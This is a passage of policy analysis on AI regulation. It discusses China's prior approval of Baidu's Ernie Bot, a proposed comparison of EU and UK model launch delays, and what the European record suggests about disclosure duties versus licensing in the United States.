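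China is the clearest example of a country where AI developers have had to wait for permission to release a product. Baidu unveiled its Ernie Bot in March 2023 but did not open it fully to the public until 31 August, after regulators had cleared it. Baidu may have used some of those five and a half months to improve the product. Chinese developers have since released many competitive models, so prior approval did not stop the industry from growing, though nobody knows how much faster it might have grown without it.

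The EU will soon provide better evidence, because companies now face fines as well as duties. Researchers could record how long each new model takes to reach users in the EU and the UK after its American release. If the average wait rose from 10 days to 40 in the EU but only from 10 to 15 in the UK, the law might account for about 25 days of the EU's 30-day increase. The comparison would miss products that companies never planned to offer in Europe, and a few unusual launches could distort the average.

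Developers are also less likely to withdraw from the United States than from a smaller market, since the leading ones have their staff, much of their computing and many of their customers there. The European record is some evidence that disclosure, testing and reporting duties, which let a company launch without waiting for approval, would not cause developers to withdraw. It is much weaker evidence about licensing, because the EU does not normally require approval before release.
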